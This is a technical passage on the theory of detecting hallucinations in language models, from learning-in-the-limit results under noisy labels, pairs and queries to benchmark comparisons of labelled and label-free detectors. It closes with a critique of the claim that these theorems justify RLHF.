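Suppose K and K ∪ {x} are both candidates, and the labellers mark x false and never correct it. If the target is K, all the labels are right. If it is K ∪ {x}, exactly one is wrong. The two streams are identical, so one uncorrected wrong label defeats every detector. Positive examples alone are always enough to judge a model that can produce only x, but here the wrong label also keeps x out of the positive examples. (The arguments about wrong labels here are elementary and do not come from the papers cited in this section.)

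The number of wrong labels a detector can tolerate depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose each statement keeps the label it first receives, and the detector is given an upper bound m on the number of statements with wrong labels.

- If two candidates differ on 2m statements or fewer, the adversary can split those statements into two groups of at most m. It labels one group to fit the first candidate and the other to fit the second. The stream then has at most m wrong labels under either target, so no detector succeeds.
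- If every two candidates differ on at least 2m + 1 statements, a learner can name the first candidate that at most m labels contradict. K always passes this test. A wrong candidate differs from K on at least 2m + 1 statements, and at most m of those have wrong labels, so at least m + 1 labels eventually contradict it.

So detection and identification are possible under the same condition, which is also the condition for an error-correcting code to repair m errors. If m is finite but unknown, every two candidates must differ on infinitely many statements. The learner can then identify K by naming the L_i with the smallest sum of i and the number of labels that contradict L_i. For K, this sum never exceeds some fixed number. Only finitely many candidates have an index that small, and the number of labels that contradict each wrong one keeps growing.

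| Collection | Fewest statements on which two candidates differ | Wrong labels that detection survives |
|---|---|---|
| All initial segments and N | 1 | None |
| All regular languages | 1 | None |
| Twin prime hypotheses that include the denials | 2 | None |
| The multiples of i, for every i | Infinitely many | Any finite number |

In the third row, the statement "there are at least 100 pairs" is false under the hypothesis that there are 99 pairs of twin primes and true under the hypothesis that there are 100. The reverse holds for its denial. If the labellers mark both statements true, a learner can tell that one label is wrong but not which.

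The simple detector that only compares the model with the statements labelled false does worse. Even for the multiples, a single true statement labelled 0 makes it output 0 forever on every model that can produce that statement.

Repeated labelling restores detection for every collection if the labellers label each statement infinitely often and make finitely many errors in total. At each step the detector takes a majority vote over the labels of each statement seen so far, counting ties as true. It outputs 0 if the model can produce a statement voted false. Only finitely many statements receive a wrong label, and correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones on each of them, so from some step on every majority is right. If 8 is true and its labels run 0, 0, 1, 1, the vote is wrong after each of the first three labels and right from the fourth, which makes a tie.

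Detection can fail even when each statement receives only finitely many wrong labels. In the running example with G = N, the adversary can label the numbers as if K were {1} until the detector outputs 0, then as if K were {1,2} until it outputs 0 again, and so on. If the detector ever stops outputting 0, K is the current finite segment and the detector is wrong from then on. Otherwise K is N, each number has received only finitely many wrong labels, and the detector is wrong each of the infinitely many times it outputs 0.

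Random errors are easier to handle than an adversary's. Suppose each label is wrong independently with probability 10%. The probability that at least half of n labels are wrong is then at most e^{-0.32n}. A detector can ignore the i-th statement in the domain until it has 10 ln i labels, which is about 138 for the millionth statement. The probabilities of a wrong majority then have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the detector uses only finitely many wrong majorities. This fails if the errors are not independent. For example, if all the labellers share a misconception about a statement, asking more labellers does not correct its label.

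### False examples and mistakes in generation

If one positive example may be false, K and K ∪ {x} can again produce the same stream of examples, so no detector or learner succeeds even when these are the only two candidates. Researchers have studied identification from imperfect examples for decades. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Jain from 1994 that allows infinitely many inaccuracies but limits their density.

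Generation is much more robust to false examples. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, report a theorem of Raman and Raman that a generator can succeed on every countable collection of infinite languages despite any finite number of false examples. They also report Mehrotra and colleagues' main finding about infinitely many false examples, which is that generation is possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of false examples tends to zero.

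The negative results about a finite number of false examples therefore concern uncountable collections. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, prove that for every i, some collection permits generation with i false examples but not with i + 1. For i = 0, this means a single false example can make generation impossible. They also construct a collection for which generation is possible with any finite number of false examples if the generator knows that number in advance, but impossible if it does not.

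Li and Zhang consider stricter kinds of generation, in which the deadline for success cannot depend on the order of the examples. For these too, one false example makes generation impossible for some collections, but any larger finite number of false examples doesn't make it impossible for any more.

In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) count a generator's false outputs instead of asking when the last one occurs. Their algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes for N candidates, so at most 19 for a million. Each candidate starts with weight 1, and each round has three steps.

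1. The generator outputs the unseen statement whose candidates have the largest total weight.
2. The adversary reveals a true statement, and every candidate that lacks it drops to weight 0.
3. Each surviving candidate that lacks the generator's output doubles its weight.

The total weight never rises. The generator could have output the statement the adversary revealed, so the candidates that contain only the generator's statement weigh at least as much as those that contain only the adversary's. When the generator makes a mistake, the first group loses all its weight and the second group's weight doubles. Each mistake therefore doubles K's weight, which can't exceed N, so the bound follows.

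For an infinite list, Kleinberg and colleagues obtain a bound that grows with the logarithm of K's position on the list, but the last mistake comes later. They also extend the method to noisy adversaries.

Detection has no similar bound, even with two candidates. Suppose the candidates are N and the even numbers, and G = N. If only even numbers appear, the detector must eventually settle on 0. That answer is wrong if K is N, and the adversary can prolong the error by delaying the first odd number.

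### Pairs in which exactly one statement is true

Li and colleagues replace single examples with unordered pairs. Each observation consists of two statements, exactly one of which is true, and the learner isn't told which. Every true statement must appear in some pair, but some false statements may never appear. K can't be empty or contain the whole domain, since each pair needs one true statement and one false one.

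The missing direction can make an easy task impossible. Suppose K is either the odd numbers or the even numbers. One positive example would identify K, but the stream {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, ... is valid for both targets.

The same thing happens with ordinary factual truth. Suppose that, for every statement, each candidate contains either the statement or its denial, but not both. Positive examples then permit detection. But a stream that pairs each statement with its denial is valid for every candidate, so it gives a detector no information about which candidate is true.

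For another collection, pairs are more reliable than positive examples. Suppose that exactly one number s is false, so that K = N∖{s}. If one positive example may be wrong, the stream 1, 2, 3, ... is valid for every s, so no learner can succeed. In a stream of pairs, every correct pair contains s, so a corrupted pair can usually be recognized because it lacks the number that the others share. For each number that has appeared, Li and colleagues' learner counts the pairs that do not contain it, then picks the number with the lowest count as s.

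In this run, s = 3 and {1,4} is corrupted because both numbers are true. Ties go to the smaller number. The last column shows the output of the detector built from this learner, for a model that can produce everything except 3.

| Step | Pair | Pairs without 1 | Pairs without 3 | Pairs without 4 | Number named false | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
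| 2 | {2,3} | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | {1,4} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | {3,5} | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | {3,4} | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | {3,6} | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If no more corrupted pairs arrive, the count for 3 stays at 1 and every other count keeps growing. The method works for any finite number of corrupted pairs and doesn't need that number as an input.

Both examples follow from an exact condition. When all the pairs are correct, a collection is identifiable if and only if it is identifiable from positive examples and, whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two share at least one statement and together cover the whole domain.

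To see why, take two such candidates, A and B. A pair is valid for both exactly when it joins a statement found only in A to one found only in B, or a statement found in both to one found in neither. A statement found in only one candidate always has a partner, since each candidate has something the other lacks. A statement found in both has a partner only if some statement is in neither. So A and B share a stream unless they have a statement in common and every statement is in at least one of them.

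Few realistic collections meet this condition, because it requires that no statement be false under two rival hypotheses. The collection of multiples fails it, since 1 is not a multiple of 2 or 3. Clean pairs are therefore strictly weaker than positive examples. Every collection that can be identified from clean pairs can also be identified from positive examples, but some can be identified only from positive examples.

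Detection from clean pairs requires the same condition as identification, although Li and colleagues don't discuss this. If some candidate L has no tell-tale set, the adversary can choose a statement d outside L and pair every true statement with it. Since d is also false under every candidate contained in L, it can serve as the false statement for those candidates too, and the strategy that defeats detectors on positive examples still works.

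Identification has stricter requirements when up to k pairs are corrupted. If neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must together cover the domain and share at least 2k + 1 statements. Each candidate also needs a finite tell-tale set, and every smaller candidate must lack at least 2k + 1 of that set's members. As with wrong labels, the factor of two arises because the adversary can divide the errors between two targets.

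Li and colleagues find that, for every k ≥ 1, some collections can be identified from positive examples with k corruptions but not from pairs with k corruptions, while for other collections the reverse holds. Suppose every candidate consists of the same infinite set plus one of infinitely many separate blocks of k + 1 statements. A learner given positive examples, k of them false, can wait until one block has appeared in full, since the false examples can't complete another. But if some statement lies outside all the candidates, even uncorrupted pairs are not enough to identify the right one.

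If the number of corrupted pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, any two candidates can have the same stream, because the adversary can fill almost every step with one uninformative pair that is valid for both. Li and colleagues say they used an AI assistant to draft and check parts of the mathematics, including the conditions for corrupted pairs, and that they checked all the proofs themselves.

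### Preferences with a direction

If a comparison such as "x is better than y" means that x is true and y is false, it contains one positive and one negative example. When every true statement appears in at least one comparison, the comparisons are at least as informative as positive examples alone.

Comparisons don't help detection if the same false statement loses every time. Suppose the running example also includes a statement d that is false under every candidate, and each comparison prefers a true number to d. Seeing d lose doesn't help to decide between N and an initial segment, so detection is still impossible. If instead every false statement eventually loses a comparison, the losers supply all the negative examples that a detector needs. Detection therefore depends on which false statements appear, as well as on which answer is preferred. A preference between two true answers, or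 between two false ones, doesn't label either answer.

### Asking about chosen statements

So far, an adversary has chosen which statements get labels. Bai and colleagues study generators and learners that can query whether a statement of their choice belongs to K. In the detection game, the detector could only make queries about G.

They prove that finitely many queries to K do not make generation possible for any additional collections, but infinitely many queries make it possible for some. Those collections must be uncountable, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already generates from every countable collection.

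Infinitely many queries are enough to identify any countable collection. A learner can ask about x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which produces a complete labelled enumeration, and apply Gold's rule. Because the learner fixes the order of the questions, the number of steps it needs depends on K but not on the adversary's stream.

Detection is therefore also possible for every countable collection, and there is a simpler, direct method. At step t the detector queries whether x_t belongs to G and whether it belongs to K. Once it finds an x_t that is in G but not in K, it outputs 0 from then on. If a model's only false output is the number 9, the detector finds it at step 9, and no adversary can delay this. The method requires someone who can answer any query the detector makes.

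Finitely many queries to K do not help detection. The following argument for this is not in Bai and colleagues' paper. Let L be a candidate with no tell-tale set, and let G = L. The adversary answers every query as if K were L. Whenever the answer is yes, it adds the queried statement to the stream and chooses a smaller candidate L′ that contains everything shown so far. It then continues with the earlier strategy. A detector that makes only finitely many queries therefore fails on L or on some L′.

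### Records of how a statement was derived

Besides labels, *computational traces* can make identification possible. A trace records the steps by which a machine accepts an example. Li and colleagues report that Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) attach a trace to each positive example. With traces, learners can identify languages across the Chomsky hierarchy, a series of increasingly broad language classes that starts with the regular languages, and can tolerate corruption to different degrees.

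A trace can help, for example, when the machine for {1,...,n} accepts a number by comparing it with n, while the machine for N accepts every number without a comparison. A single trace that records the comparison then reveals n, whereas no finite set of numbers without traces could rule out N.

The traces in the earlier work come from explicit machine models and need a very large vocabulary. Charikar and Kleinberg (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, define traces directly from the languages. Their traces allow identification for any collection of languages, using an alphabet proportional in size to the one the languages are written in.

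These theorems are about identification, so detection follows by the first conversion. The stream still contains only true examples, so nobody has to label falsehoods. The traces must carry the right information about K, though, and someone has to supply them, because ordinary text does not include a record of the process that makes its statements true.

### Statements that are true but unsafe

A developer may want a model to avoid some true statements as well as all false ones. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown language H, the set of harmful statements. The learner sees members of K with the label 1 and members of H with the label 0. A statement in both languages eventually appears with both labels. The safe language is K∖H, the part of K that is not harmful.

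They prove that no learner can identify the safe language in general. Let K be the set of all integers, where the even numbers from 0 upward are harmful and perhaps some negative numbers are too. The adversary waits until the learner names the language in which all negative numbers are safe, then reveals that −1 is harmful. Once the learner treats −2 and everything below it as safe, the adversary reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on downward. If at some step the learner never names the language that fits, the adversary reveals no more harmful numbers below 0, and the learner is wrong. Otherwise all the negative numbers turn out to be harmful, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

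Anastasopoulos and colleagues attribute the result to harmful examples being only a subset of the negative ones. But in this construction, every unsafe integer belongs to H and eventually gets the label 0. The learner instead lacks confirmed safe examples, because a member of K may later turn out to be harmful.

A detector can still succeed on this construction even though identification is impossible, as with streams of only false statements. It needs to decide whether everything the model can produce is safe. Every candidate for K in the construction has a tell-tale set, so the detector can use the first conversion to check the model against K. It can check the model against H by looking for outputs with the label 0.

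The second theorem shows that no algorithm can safely generate for all collections, because such an algorithm could also identify the target in every collection from positive examples, which is impossible. The safety requirement therefore makes generation much harder.

The difficulty comes partly from what the generator must do when K∖H is finite or empty. It would then run out of safe statements, so the definition requires it to settle on a special symbol instead. Deciding when to do so is close to hallucination detection, and a short derivation, separate from the paper's proof, makes the link exact. If every statement is replaced with infinitely many copies, K∖H is infinite unless K lies inside H. If K is then a model's output set G and H is the set of truths, the generator settles on the special symbol exactly when everything the model can produce is true. Such a generator would therefore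 detect hallucinations whenever G is one of the candidates, which is all the second conversion needs to identify the target.

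## Experiments with detectors trained with and without labelled errors

Karbasi and colleagues write that their theorems give "formal validation" to experiments in which labelled errors improved hallucination detectors. They also call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection to succeed.

Experiments of this kind neither confirm nor refute the theorems, even when a detector does well without labelled errors or badly with them. The theorems concern verdicts on everything a model can output, and these verdicts must stay correct forever after some step. An experiment only counts a detector's mistakes on a finite set of individual answers. The impossibility result doesn't apply to a single answer x, because a detector can settle the case G = {x} from true statements alone.

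Experiments can show whether the theorems' assumptions resemble practice. The impossibility theorem lets G be any set, whatever the truth is, so the model's behaviour may carry no information about K. The possibility theorem assumes that every false statement eventually receives a label.

### Scoring a detector

Most practical detectors give each answer a score, with higher scores indicating that hallucination is more likely. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible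 pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of correct and hallucinated answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 78%. A threshold that catches 80% of the hallucinations then also flags 40% of the correct answers. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, the detector flags 80 of them and about 360 correct ones.

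Experiments also need a way to decide which answers count as hallucinated. Many studies used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements and found that the two often disagree. When they used a measure closer to human judgement, such as a language model acting as judge, the performance of several established detectors dropped by up to 45.9%. Simple rules based on answer length could rival complex detectors. Older published scores may therefore overstate how well detectors recognise falsehoods.

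### The studies behind the claim

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, uses no labels. It samples several responses to the same prompt and treats a claim as suspect if the other samples don't support it. Manakul et al. tested it on biographical passages written by GPT-3.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier called SAPLMA on a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The training sentences covered topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, and each was labelled true or false. According to Karbasi and colleagues, SAPLMA significantly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities.

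In more recent measurements, neither method is consistently better. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested both on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. SAPLMA had the higher AUROC on trivia questions (84% to 75%), and SelfCheckGPT had the higher AUROC on school mathematics problems (79% to 72%).

According to Karbasi and colleagues, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) found that language models are poor at judging other models' responses, and Tyen and colleagues (2023) found that even a little human feedback makes models much better at finding errors. Newer models do fairly well at a related task, judging their own answers. In a 2026 benchmark, self-judging had an average AUROC of 71% to 72% on two Qwen3 models, higher than any other label-free method.

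The last study, by Niu and colleagues, produced RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting statements that the supplied documents or data don't support. It contains 17,790 responses from six language models to 2,965 prompts, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated parts (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*). Karbasi and colleagues cite RAGTruth as evidence that training on labelled errors improves detection. The dataset is still used, but later work has shown that a high score on the whole of it can be misleading.

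### The same answers with and without labels

Detectors can be compared fairly only if they judge the same answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked each answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers.

Five detectors are classifiers trained on these marks: SAPLMA, MIND, SEP, PRISM and ICR Probe. The overview of methods lists MIND as unsupervised, but the benchmark's version trains on labels because MIND's original way of producing training data doesn't suit every task. Two others, CCS and HaloScope, use labels only for smaller choices, such as whether a high or low score means "false". The other nine use no labels, and one of them, SelfCheckGPT, appears in two versions.

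The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the 17 datasets. The last two columns average the benchmark's figures for each group, excluding CCS and HaloScope.

| Model | Best detector trained on labels | Best label-free detector | Average of the 5 trained on labels | Average of the 10 label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
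| Qwen3 8B | 75.7 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75.7 | 70.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

The best detectors trained with labels score about four to six points higher than the best ones trained without them. Detectors can beat chance without labels, and training on labels doesn't guarantee a good detector. ICR Probe trains on labels but averages only 59% to 61%, below most of the label-free methods.

Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, is the best label-free detector on Llama 3.1 8B and one of the simplest. It beats both versions of SelfCheckGPT on three of the four models. It is also much faster, because SelfCheckGPT needs five extra answers to each question. In a timing test, 100 questions took about 440 seconds with SelfCheckGPT and less than five seconds with perplexity.

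The advantage of labels varies with the task, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B show.

| Task | Best detector trained on labels | Best label-free detector |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| Answers based on supplied documents | 80.2 | 73.0 |
| Summaries | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Problems that apply scientific theorems | 80.5 | 73.9 |
| Computer code | 71.2 | 72.1 |
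| Use of software tools | 93.2 | 83.2 |
| Multilingual questions | 72.7 | 73.8 |

Detectors trained on labels lead on all four models in question answering, supplied documents, scientific problems and tool use. On the other four tasks, each kind of detector leads in 8 of the 16 comparisons. Some of these leads are weak evidence because the test sets are small. One of the two code datasets has only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, and the 95% confidence interval for SAPLMA's AUROC on it runs from 56% to 94%.

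These comparisons don't separate the effect of labels from the effect of access to the model's hidden states. All five detectors trained on labels read the hidden states, while most of the label-free ones use only the model's text or output probabilities. It is better to compare detectors that all read hidden states. Those that use few or no labels (CCS, HaloScope and EigenScore) average between 57% and 65% on the four models, whereas SAPLMA and MIND average between 73% and 78%. This is the best evidence in the benchmark for Karbasi and colleagues' view that labels help.

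Without labels, a detector can mistake another property for truth. CCS looks for a property of the hidden states that takes opposite values for a statement and its denial. Truth is such a property, but so is the presence of a negation, and Dubanowska and colleagues cite work in which CCS picked out negated sentences instead of false ones. Unlabelled pairs fail in the formal game for the same reason, since a stream that pairs every statement with its denial fits every candidate for K.

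The benchmark gives detectors trained on labels an advantage, because their training and test examples come from the same dataset. It also inflates the results of weak detectors of every kind, because Li and colleagues use the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score means hallucination. A detector with an AUROC of 45% therefore counts as one with 55%, and no result can fall below 50%. An average of 57% is thus weak evidence that a detector has any ability, but this procedure cannot easily explain an average above 70%.

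The number of labels matters too. The timing test used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, about 60 of them for training. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 58%, compared with 85% for SAR, a label-free method that weights the probabilities of sampled answers by how similar the answers are. On the full versions of the same datasets, SAPLMA averaged 72.5% and SAR 70.4%. SAR does no training, so its 14-point drop on the full datasets must come from noise in the small test sets, which had only about 20 answers each. That noise also affects SAPLMA's score, so the test only suggests that a few dozen labels are too few for it.

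### Why a model's uncertainty says something about truth

A detector that examines only the model can't beat chance unless the model's behaviour is related to the truth. In the running example, a model that affirms every number behaves the same whether K is N or {1,...,100}, so any score based on its behaviour is also the same.

Real models learn from text about the world, so their behaviour is related to the truth. If the training text lacks a person's birthday, as in the earlier example, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, two sampled answers have a 1 in 365 chance of agreeing. If the text often repeats another person's birthday, the samples for that person nearly always agree. A detector can therefore separate known from unknown birthdays by comparing samples, without labelled false dates. In effect, the training text supplies the positive examples, and the model's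 uncertainty indicates which facts it did not learn.

This relation between uncertainty and truth depends on the model, so it has to be measured. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) found no such relation in the confidence of LLaDA, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked words. On trivia questions, its average confidence was 95.1% when it was right and 95.0% when it was wrong, and the AUROC was 50%. Disagreement between its samples was a better signal, with AUROCs of 61% to 66% on three datasets. A model's stated confidence is also a weak signal in the OpenHalDet benchmark, where it averages 58% to 64%.

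### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing samples should fail when a model has learned something false. If the training text often repeats a wrong birthday, the model gives that date every time, just as it would give a correct one.

Darshan and colleagues tested this on four models and three sets of factual questions. They sampled three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if none contained the right answer. They then separated repeated errors, where at least two of the wrong answers agreed, from varying errors, where all three differed. Disagreement between samples distinguished varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 80% to 96%. For repeated errors, the AUROC was only 34% to 55%.

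An overall score can hide this difference. For LLaDA on trivia questions, the overall AUROC of 61% is the weighted average of 51% on the 77% of errors that the model repeats and 96% on the other 23%.

Darshan and colleagues point out that the comparison is partly circular, because the detector scores the same agreement between answers that defines the two groups. They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other signals.

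- Two measures of how much the full responses differ, one based on words and the other on meaning, still found varying errors easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap shrank from between 35 and 46 points to between 8 and 29.
- On the two models that fill in masked words, a classifier used only the way the model had filled in a single answer. For LLaDA the gap was 9 to 12 points. For the other model, Dream, it was 4 to 16 points and statistically significant on only one of the three datasets.

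The classifier in the last test reached an AUROC of 60% to 79% on repeated errors, so these errors can be detected better than chance. It was trained on labelled answers, which fits the view that labels help where agreement between samples fails. But it also had information about the model's internal process that the sample comparisons lacked, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

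Repeated errors make up 59% to 77% of hallucinated questions for three of the models, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. A label-free detector that works on one model may therefore miss most of another model's errors, even on the same questions.

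A model can also repeat an error even when it has the relevant knowledge. Tong and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chooses Clapton. The researchers suggest that the training text links Clapton to the record label so strongly that this link outweighs the other clue.

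They distinguish distraction by the wording of the question from three other kinds of error: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge and unstable reasoning. They expect uncertainty to reveal missing knowledge and unstable reasoning, but not confident wrong knowledge, which requires outside evidence to detect. The benchmark results fit this scheme only loosely. By their classification, wrong knowledge accounts for 48% of the errors on trivia questions and 5% of those on questions about scientists. Yet SelfCheckGPT does better on the trivia, with an AUROC of 75%, than on the scientists, where its AUROC is 58%. Even on questions about scientists for which the model has the relevant knowledge, SelfCheckGPT reaches only 59%. Distraction is the most common kind of error on those questions, so it may also produce repeated errors.

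Detectors can work very well with outside evidence. MiniCheck, which compares answers with documents, has an AUROC of 81% on the questions about scientists when it receives their full profiles. A version that contrasts the two possible answers reaches 99%. In the terms of the game, the profiles are positive examples. When exactly one of two answers is right, support for one also counts against the other, so true statements serve as negative examples. The method needs documents that contain the answer. On school mathematics, the same two versions score 56% and 51%, little better than chance.

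### Detectors trained on labels and then moved to new material

A detector trained on labels may learn a feature that correlates with the labels in its training data, rather than truth. RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contain hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 71.2%, slightly above the 70.4% an earlier paper reported for SAPLMA.

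SAPLMA can learn the same shortcut, because a model's hidden states show which task it is doing. A simple classifier identified the business descriptions from the hidden states without error. When Dubanowska and colleagues ran SAPLMA, its AUROC was 75% on the three tasks together, but only 55% to 60% on each task separately. Much of the pooled score therefore seems to come from telling the tasks apart.

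They then took detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROCs of all five detectors fell to between 48% and 55%. The strongest on RAGTruth, a simple classifier on the hidden states, dropped from 80% to 51%. SAPLMA can also fail on much smaller changes. In a study by Levinstein and Herrmann, cited by Dubanowska and colleagues, negating the test sentences reduced its accuracy to chance, possibly because it had learned to recognise sentences that are both true and free of negation.

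These failures illustrate the difference between listing errors, as the detector in the proof of the possibility theorem does, and generalising from them. SAPLMA judges new answers by a pattern that fitted its training labels. Gold's learner can also be wrong about new statements for a while, but later labels correct it. SAPLMA receives no labels after training, so nothing corrects the pattern if it fails on new material.

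Dubanowska and colleagues say their results don't prove that such detectors can never generalise. Tong and colleagues report one that does better. For each question with two possible answers, their method measures how much neutralising each keyword in the question changes the model's preference between the answers. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the rest. If the model was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often makes it prefer the correct answer, whereas if it was right, removing the keyword that supported its answer tends to leave it without a clear preference. A classifier trained on labelled answers uses these changes to judge whether the original answer was correct.

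Tong and colleagues trained this classifier only on questions about scientists and tested it, without adjusting it, on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUROC was 93%, compared with 61% for SAPLMA and 56% for ICR Probe. The new questions had the same two-answer format as the training questions, so the result shows transfer to new topics but not to new tasks. The new questions may also have been easier, since the classifier's AUROC on questions about scientists was only 79%.

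## Whether the theorems support human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues draw a practical conclusion from their two theorems. Their argument has four steps.

1. A detector that receives only true statements fails for every collection that is not identifiable.
2. A detector that also receives false statements, labelled as false, succeeds for every countable collection.
3. RLHF supplies information about which statements are false.
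4. The theorems therefore support RLHF and help to explain why developers have found it indispensable.

Steps 1 and 2 are the theorems. Step 3 is a claim about how developers train language models, and the paper supports it only with two citations.

In the usual form of RLHF, people compare a language model's answers and choose the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to predict these choices. Further training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher.

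### The argument at its strongest

The theorems are about a program that evaluates text, and they are relevant to RLHF because its reward model does this too. The reward model can't give false answers low scores unless it can distinguish them from true ones. One could object that RLHF trains the program that writes the text, but that training relies on the reward model's scores.

Kalavasis and colleagues had already proved that, for every countable collection, labelled falsehoods also let a text generator avoid errors without giving up breadth. They suggested that feedback after the initial training on text "can be crucial" for reducing hallucinations while limiting mode collapse.

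In their second 2024 paper, Kalavasis and colleagues extend the negative half of this result to error rates. They note that if a collection is not identifiable, positive examples alone can't guarantee a generator whose hallucination rate is lower under K than under every other candidate. For example, suppose the candidates are N and every set N∖{k}, and K is N∖{7}. A model that never produces 7 makes no errors under either K or N, so its hallucination rate is not lower under K.

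RLHF also has a practical advantage over the labelled stream in the theorem. Raters judge the model's own answers, so they soon find a false one if the model often errs. An adversary choosing the stream can spend any length of time showing falsehoods that the model never produces.

### Whether negative examples are necessary

Karbasi and colleagues' phrase "fundamentally necessary" is stronger than what they prove. Their informal statement of the first theorem says that detection is typically impossible "without additional assumptions or signals". Labelled falsehoods are one such signal, and the second theorem shows that they are sufficient. Proving them necessary would require ruling out every other assumption and signal, but detection also works without labelled falsehoods if the collection of candidates is finite, if no candidate contains another, or if each true statement comes with a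 suitable computational trace.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe another signal. Suppose a generator produces all the truths and nothing else, and a learner can ask whether all of the generator's output lies inside a given candidate. If the candidates are N and the sets N∖{k}, the learner asks about one more k at each step. It names N until the answer is yes for some N∖{k}, and names that set from then on. Nobody has to label a false statement. Kalavasis and colleagues consider this access impractical, since it isn't clear when a program could answer such questions.

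A complete reference list is a more practical version of the same idea, though most subjects don't have one. If a manual lists every function in a software library, a detector can treat any function name missing from the manual as false. The manual contains only positive examples, but knowing that the list is complete makes each omission a negative example.

Step 1 also simplifies what happens before RLHF. Karbasi and colleagues assume that the initial training text contains only members of the target language, but real text also contains falsehoods, some of them next to a correction. A page about common misconceptions, for example, gives a model negative examples before raters give any feedback.

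### What raters record

RLHF usually records preferences, and a preference between two false answers labels neither of them. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and predicts that raters will prefer answer a to answer b with probability

$$\Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the score that separates false answers from true ones.

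Suppose one question has a true answer and a false one, and another has two false answers, one worse than the other. If raters choose the better answer 88% of the time in both cases, scores of 2 and 0 fit both questions. Any cut-off that rejects the false answer with a score of 2 also rejects the true answer.

Raters can supply the missing cut-off if "I don't know" is one of the answers they compare. If they rank it below every true answer and above every false one, its score separates the two groups. Developers can also ask raters to mark each answer as true or false, which is closer to the labels in the theorem.

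Coverage is a separate problem, because raters may be able to judge only a small share of a model's answers. If 100 raters each judge 200 answers a day for 250 days, they produce five million labels. A model that gives a million answers a day reaches that number in five days. Long arguments are even harder to cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on checking olympiad proofs for reinforcement learning: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." An OpenAI model soon reached a gold-medal score on such problems, apparently without expert feedback on every step. Three former olympiad winners graded its proofs in the final test.

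Training also changes the model, whereas G stays fixed in the theorem. The simplest form of feedback training removes an output from G whenever a rater labels it false. In the earlier example, where K is {1,...,6} and the model produces the number k with probability 2^{-k}, the error rate starts at about 1.6%. Once raters have labelled the numbers up to 10, the model no longer produces 7, 8, 9 or 10, and its error rate falls to about 0.1%. It has also kept every true output. But it can still produce 11 and all larger numbers, and however long the labelling continues, G never becomes a subset of K, so the model still hallucinates by the game's definition.

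### Feedback training and factual accuracy

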